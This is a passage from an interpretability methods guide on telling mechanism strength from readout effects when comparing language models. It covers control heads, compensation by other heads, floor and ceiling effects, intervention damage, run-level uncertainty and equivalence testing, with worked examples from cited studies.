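Before any of these, it is worth confirming that the intervention changed the model at all. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, ablated attention heads that a published method links to social bias. In one early run, the ablation code had detached without warning, and the output looked exactly like a genuine null result. Alam then required every ablation to change both the next-token probabilities and the generated text.

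### A second measure of strength

Two measures of the same head can give very different results. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed Pythia models as they learned to complete sentences like Sun and Toneva's about John and Mary, where the right answer is the name that appears only once. In the fully trained models, one head lowers the logit of the repeated name, "John". The table shows how much this head attends to the second "John" and its direct contribution to that name's logit.

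| Model and training step | Attention | Direct contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 160M, step 2,000 | 0.009 | −0.03 |
| 160M, step 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.34 |
| 160M, step 143,000 | 0.934 | −6.22 |
| 410M, step 2,000 | 0.062 | −0.005 |
| 410M, step 3,000 | 0.722 | −0.25 |
| 410M, step 143,000 | 0.336 | −2.10 |

Steps 3,000 and 143,000 of the 160M model look reasonably well matched on attention, but the head contributes almost five times as much at the later step. In the 410M model, attention halves between these steps while the contribution grows more than eightfold. A researcher who matched on attention alone would report the remaining difference in strength as a readout effect.

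Even two measures based on the same attention weights can disagree. In *Inherited Heads*, Das (2026) looked for heads that track a particular speaker in three audio language models, which answer questions about recordings. The paper ranked each model's heads once by the amount of attention on that speaker and once by that speaker's share of the head's attention to the audio. The two top-100 lists shared 69 heads in one model, 37 in another and only 4 in the third.

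The second measure shouldn't share a term with the measure of behaviour. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) tried to test whether comprehension and production fail together in language models, but withdrew the result because both scores contained the log-probability of the correct token. That shared term explained most of the variation in each score and was enough to make them correlate. A head's direct contribution to a logit raises the same problem when that logit is also the measure of behaviour, because the logit is a sum that includes the contribution.

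Multiplying the remaining gap in strength by the readout gain gives the amount of the behaviour that the gap could account for. With a gain of 3, a gap of 0.05 could account for 0.15, so a readout effect of 0.15 would not be convincing.

### Control heads

Control heads serve the same purpose as the control layers in Gupta and colleagues' study and receive the same intervention as the selected heads. Intervening on random heads shows the effect of changing that many heads, and drawing them from the same layers as the selected heads also controls for depth. Random heads may not attend to the relevant tokens or write as much as the selected heads do, so a better control also matches these properties.

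Dahiya and Blondin used a demanding version of this design to study a temporary failure during training. At step 2,000, the 160M model preferred "Mary" to "John" on only 32% of prompts, below the 50% expected by chance. Nine other training runs of this size also fell below chance, to between 15% and 36%. Dahiya and Blondin attribute the dip to heads that already copy the repeated name while the head that later suppresses it still barely works.

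To test the copying heads, they replaced each head's output at the last token with its average output on other prompts in which no name was repeated. This raised the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name. They then compared the selected heads with 200 control sets from the same layers. The controls were matched on six properties:

- attention from the last token to the first mention of the repeated name
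- attention to its second mention
- attention to the correct name
- the size of the head's output
- the output's direct contribution to the repeated name
- how specifically the information the head takes from the first mention identifies the name there

The comparison covers the official 160M model and a separately trained model of the same size. The three-name margin in the table compares the correct name's logit with that of the repeated name or an unrelated name, whichever is higher.

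| Model and outcome | Change with selected heads | Range over 200 control sets |
|---|---|---|
| Official, logit difference | +1.092 | −0.023 to +0.056 |
| Official, three-name margin | +0.410 | −0.023 to +0.054 |
| Separately trained, logit difference | +0.319 | −0.007 to +0.316 |
| Separately trained, three-name margin | +0.240 | −0.016 to +0.250 |

In the official model, the selected heads have a twentyfold lead over the best control set on the logit difference. In the separately trained model, they lead the best control set by only 0.003 on that measure and fall behind it on the three-name margin. The p-value for the logit difference is 0.005 in both models, the lowest value 200 controls can give, so it doesn't reflect how much the leads differ. Researchers should therefore report the range of the controls as well. The 200 control sets also overlap heavily, since the official model has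 only 99 other heads in the relevant layers.

Controls can also show that most of an effect doesn't depend on the choice of heads. *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) studied two vision-language models. Each question marked a point in one image and asked which of four points in another image corresponded to it. Zhang selected heads that carry information between the images and trained only the weights that determine their attention. Accuracy rose from 43.0% to 71.2% in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 35.4% to 60.5% in InternVL3.5-8B.

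Training random heads in the same layers produced about 90% of this gain. But the random heads sent less than half as much attention between the images as the selected heads, which might explain why they did slightly worse. Zhang therefore added control heads matched on this attention. The last column shows the share of the gap between random and selected heads that the matched heads closed.

| Model and weights trained | Selected heads | Attention-matched heads | Random heads | Gap closed |
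|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, queries and keys | 71.2% | 67.9% | 67.7% | 7% |
| Qwen, queries only | 67.4% | 65.2% | 63.8% | 40% |
| InternVL, queries and keys | 60.5% | 58.0% | 58.4% | −16% |
| InternVL, queries only | 58.1% | 53.7% | 53.5% | 5% |

The amount of attention explains a substantial part of the selected heads' advantage in only one of the four comparisons. Each comparison is between sets of heads within one model, not between models. Zhang matched the heads' attention on synthetic shapes, but on the photographs used for training and testing, the control heads sent 1.3 to 1.7 times as much attention between the images as the selected heads.

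Another of Zhang's interventions spreads each selected head's attention evenly over the first image without changing the total. On synthetic shapes and on different views of the same scene, this lowered accuracy by 17 to 32 points, compared with at most 7 points in any control set. Because the amount of attention stayed the same, the drop must come from where the heads attend.

A single random control is not enough. In one of Das's models, accuracy varied by 64 percentage points across five layer-matched random sets, while in another it varied by less than 3. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026), ablating five selected heads in Pythia-1B lowered accuracy at continuing sequences, such as the days of the week, by 38 points. Ablating ten random sets from the same layers lowered it by 21 points on average, with a standard deviation of 29.5, so the selected heads' effect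 was within one standard deviation of the random average. Reaching a p-value of 0.05 takes at least 19 random sets, because the lowest possible p-value with k sets is 1/(k + 1).

When comparing models, researchers should put the controls through the same matching procedure as the selected heads, in both directions, and compare their values of M. Controls are also possible when researchers change strength through the training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* delayed induction heads by removing the training examples that most promoted them, while removing the same number of random examples had almost no effect. The heads eventually reached similar scores either way, so researchers who use this method to make models differ in strength have to compare the models before the scores converge.

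### Compensation by other heads

Equal strength in the named head doesn't guarantee equal total strength, because later components can replace part of what an intervention removes (self-repair). Heads in the same layer don't receive the changed head's output, so they can't respond to the change, but they may already be doing the same job.

Suppose models A and B both have a readout gain of 2, and their named heads have strengths of 0.8 and 0.4. A researcher lowers A's head to 0.4, but a later head in A makes up half of the loss. A's total strength is now 0.6, so its behaviour measures 1.2 and B's measures 0.8. The researcher will wrongly attribute the difference of 0.4 to readout, which is the same in both models.

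Ablating groups of heads separately and then together can expose this problem. In Pythia-1B, Xu ablated two groups of late heads on the task with the two names. Removing the heads that attend to the correct name raised accuracy by 7 points, and removing the heads that attend to the repeated name lowered it by 33. If the effects were independent, removing both groups would lower accuracy by about 26 points, but it lowered accuracy by 53, and the model then scored the wrong name higher than the correct one on average.

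Compensation can also make M depend on the direction of the exchange. Zhang trained all the attention layers of both models, then exchanged only the selected heads' attention between the original and trained versions. Giving the original Qwen model the trained attention produced 35% of the improvement, but restoring the original attention in the trained model removed only 16%. In InternVL, the figures were 28% and 3%. If the relationship were linear, the InternVL figures would mean that the original model had more than nine times the readout gain of the trained one. Zhang's explanation is that training also improved other routes, which keep working when the selected heads are reset. Part of the asymmetry also arose because the exchange didn't cover every position. Restoring the heads' original attention at all positions removed 20% of the improvement in Qwen and 8% in InternVL.

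How compensation varies with model size is unclear. In Dahiya and Blondin's fully trained models, replacing the suppressing head's output with its average removed 70% of the logit difference at 160M parameters, 57% at 410M and 49% at 1B. Larger models might compensate more for the replaced output, or they might spread the computation over more heads from the start, as Armstrong's larger instruct models seemed to, but three models are too few to tell.

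After the intervention, the researcher can check for compensation by measuring every head that could do the same job and comparing the totals. The researcher can also hold the later heads' outputs at their original values and see whether the result changes.

A different mechanism in the readout can cause similar confusion. An early and a fully trained Pythia model with matched copying heads would still behave very differently, largely because the suppressing head is strong in only one of them. When Dahiya and Blondin copied that head's final weights into the early checkpoints, this closed 35% to 68% of the gap in logit difference. The gap is a readout effect when the copying heads are the mechanism being compared, but much of it is a strength effect when the suppressing head is.

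### Floors and ceilings

A real difference in readout may not show when behaviour is near its limit. Replacing the suppressing head's output in the 1B Pythia model halved the logit difference, from 3.23 to 1.63, but accuracy stayed at 99%. In the 160M model, accuracy fell to 78%. A researcher who measured only accuracy could conclude that the larger model doesn't use the head. Xu found the same pattern in OLMoE, an open model that activates only some of its parameters for each token. Ablating heads that attend to the repeated name cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95 but left accuracy almost unchanged.

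The opposite problem occurs during the dip. On 98.7% of prompts at step 2,000, the 160M model's most likely next token is neither of the two names. Its generated answers therefore give almost no information about which name it ranks higher, although its logits clearly favor the wrong one.

Logit differences can also mislead, because they can improve just because the wrong name's logit has fallen, even if an unrelated name now has a higher logit than both the right and wrong names. When Dahiya and Blondin used the three-name margin, the 95% interval for the effect of replacing the copying heads excluded zero in two of four models, compared with all four for the logit difference.

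A simple test is to raise and lower the mechanism's strength slightly in each model. If behaviour moves in only one direction, the researcher needs a finer measure or a different set of prompts.

### Damage that looks like an effect

Unusable answers need a separate count in each model, because an intervention that breaks a model can look like a success. In one of Alam's tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ablating the supposed bias heads appeared to lower the rate of unfair answers by 0.127, but 31% of the answers had become impossible to classify, so Alam excluded the test. In one of Das's models, the heads with the most attention on the chosen speaker directed the answer to that speaker on only 1.7% of trials. On 69.7% of trials the description matched nobody in the recording, compared with 40.0% without any intervention, so the low success rate doesn't show that these heads steer the model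 towards the wrong speakers.

When a model is below chance, replacing part of its internal state with noise can improve its performance. During the dip, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the 160M model's internal state at the second mention of the repeated name with random noise of the same size. The logit difference rose by 0.920, almost as much as with the state from a matched prompt (0.953). The improvement therefore came from removing harmful information, and the content of the new state hardly mattered.

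Unusual internal states are another warning that an accuracy drop may be misleading. When Zhang completely blocked the selected heads' attention between the images, Qwen's accuracy on the synthetic shapes fell by 17.4 points. But the size of the model's internal state left its normal range on 49% of the questions, and accuracy on the rest fell by only 3.1 points. Spreading the attention evenly gives much better evidence, because the size left its normal range on only 4.6% of the questions and accuracy on the rest fell by 18.0 points.

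Raising attention to one place lowers it elsewhere. At the strength where Das's intervention reached its full effect, four fifths of the attention the chosen speaker gained came from the prompt text and the start token, and only a fifth came from the other speakers.

Measuring prediction loss on ordinary text takes little compute and can reveal general damage, but it can miss a specific failure. In the 160M Pythia model, for example, the loss improved steadily throughout the dip. The researcher should therefore also test tasks close to the one under study. Training InternVL's selected heads to match points in photographs lowered the model's accuracy at matching familiar synthetic shapes from 93% to 78%, while training the attention-matched heads left that accuracy at 91%.

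### Prompts are not models

Testing more prompts doesn't make up for having too few training runs, as Liao and Liang's results showed. Suppose a researcher tests R training runs of each model on P prompts per run. If runs differ with a standard deviation of σ_run and prompts within a run with a standard deviation of σ_prompt, the standard error of the difference between the models is roughly

SE = √(2(σ_run²/R + σ_prompt²/(RP)))

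If σ_run = 0.2 and σ_prompt = 0.5, the standard error with one run of each model and 200 prompts is 0.29. With 20,000 prompts it is still 0.28. Spreading the 200 prompts over five runs of each model, with 40 in each run, reduces it to 0.14. A researcher who ignored the variation between runs would calculate 0.05 in both cases with 200 prompts and be far too confident.

Pooling observations from a few groups can also create a correlation that doesn't exist within the groups. Alam pooled 220 responses to four styles of prompt and found a correlation of −0.758 between the score of the supposed bias heads and response length, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁴². Within individual styles, the correlation ranged from −0.68 to +0.22. The styles differed in both score and length, and four styles are very few data points. Pooling prompts from several language models has the same effect, because any difference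 between the models can look like a relationship between strength and behaviour.

With one data point per model, even strong relationships are hard to establish. A rank correlation of 0.57 across eight models has a p-value of 0.139. Saldaña Ulloa found a correlation of −0.68 across six models, with a p-value of 0.14, and withdrew the claim it was meant to support. If five models give a rank correlation of 0.90, the exact two-sided p-value is still 0.08. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, all five pairs of base and instruct models differ in the same direction, which gives a p-value of 0.06 in a sign test.

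Related models provide even weaker evidence. Zhang reports rank correlations of about 0.9 or more between accuracy and how selectively the heads attend to the marked point. But the models in each correlation are all versions of one original model, mostly trained on the same data. Each correlation describes those versions well, but the versions are not independent evidence about vision-language models in general.

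When several training runs are available, resampling can combine the uncertainty from runs and prompts.

1. Draw training runs of each model at random, with replacement.
2. Draw prompt templates with replacement, then prompts within each template. Use the same prompts for every run.
3. Repeat the match, including the choice of scaling factor or matched cases, because it is also uncertain.
4. Calculate the difference in behaviour at equal strength.
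5. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling templates as well as prompts can make the interval much wider. For the copying heads in the separately trained 160M model, the interval for the change in logit difference was 0.110 to 0.248 when Dahiya and Blondin resampled only the prompts, and 0.004 to 0.362 when they resampled templates too. They had only three or four templates per model, so the wider interval is approximate.

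In their nine additional training runs, replacing the second mention of the repeated name with another name raised the logit difference every time, by 1.08 on average with a standard deviation of 0.27. Treating each run as one observation gives a 95% interval of about 0.87 to 1.28 for the mean. But most released models exist in only one run, so comparing two of them supports a claim about those two checkpoints only.

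### Claiming that there is no readout effect

A nonsignificant difference doesn't show that the readouts are the same, because a small or noisy study will often miss a real difference. To claim no readout effect, the researcher has to choose an equivalence margin δ in advance, the largest difference too small to matter. If the 90% confidence interval for the difference at equal strength lies entirely between −δ and δ, the researcher can conclude that any readout effect at that strength is smaller than the margin. This is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level.

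The natural difference between the models is a sensible basis for the margin. In the first numerical example, that difference is 0.4, so a researcher who regards a fifth of it as negligible would set δ to 0.08. An interval from −0.03 to 0.06 would then support a claim of equivalence, but one from −0.15 to 0.25 would be inconclusive. The margin also determines how closely the strengths must match. With a gain of 3, a remaining strength gap of 0.027 would by itself produce a difference of about 0.08, which is the whole margin. Claiming that the strengths are equal is also a claim of equivalence, so it needs its own margin.

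An estimated difference within the bound doesn't by itself establish equivalence. Dahiya and Blondin tested whether the way the copying heads divide their attention between the two mentions limits copying more than an even split would. All seven estimated differences were smaller than their bound of 0.02, but none of the 95% intervals that accounted for templates lay entirely within it. They rightly describe the effects as small and don't claim equivalence.

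A null result is also more convincing if the same method can detect a real effect. Alam found that ablating the supposed bias heads didn't reduce unfair answers, then ablated heads that scored highly on fair answers. This reliably stopped the models from declining to choose between social groups, so the method could detect an effect of that size.

### From results to claims

The first six rows assume that all five checks succeeded.

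| Pattern of results | Permitted claim |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and strength both differ, with no match | The models differ in both. The cause of the behavioural difference is unknown. |
| The difference at equal strength lies within the margin | Unequal strength is enough to explain the behavioural difference, up to the margin. |
| A difference remains, tested at one strength | Unequal strength on this measure doesn't explain the whole difference. The rest could come from the gain or the constant a. |
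| A difference remains and changes with strength | The readout gains differ over the tested range, on the stated scale. |
| A difference remains and is equally large at several strengths | Something other than this mechanism's strength or gain separates the models. |
| The interval includes zero but extends beyond the margin | The result is inconclusive. |
| The models match on one measure of strength but not on another | The result applies only to the matched measure. |
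| Control heads move behaviour about as much | The effect isn't specific to the mechanism. |
| M differs between the two directions | The gains may differ, or other heads may compensate. |
| Behaviour is at a floor or ceiling | The comparison can't show whether the readouts differ. |
| The intervention damages the output | The comparison doesn't support a claim about the readout. |

A report of a matched comparison should include:

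- **Mechanism and readout:** the heads or circuit in each model, and where the readout begins.
- **Strength:** each model's strength before and after matching, on two measures and the same prompts.
- **Match:** the method, the tolerance, and the number of prompts, checkpoints or models left out.
- **Behaviour:** the natural difference and the difference at each matched strength, with the scale and the direction of any intervention.
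- **Controls:** how the control heads were chosen, and the result for every set.
- **Side effects:** changes in other heads, the share of unusable answers, and performance on other tasks.
- **Uncertainty:** the number of independent training runs, what the intervals resample, and any equivalence margin.
- **Failed matches:** the range of strengths in each model and the reason why they could not be made equal.

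If matching was impossible, researchers can write: "On the same prompts, the mechanism's strength ranged from 0.7 to 0.9 in model A and from 0.2 to 0.4 in model B, so we had no cases of equal strength to compare. Scaling the mechanism in either model far enough to match the other damaged that model's output. We therefore cannot tell whether the behavioural difference comes from the mechanism's strength or from its readout."
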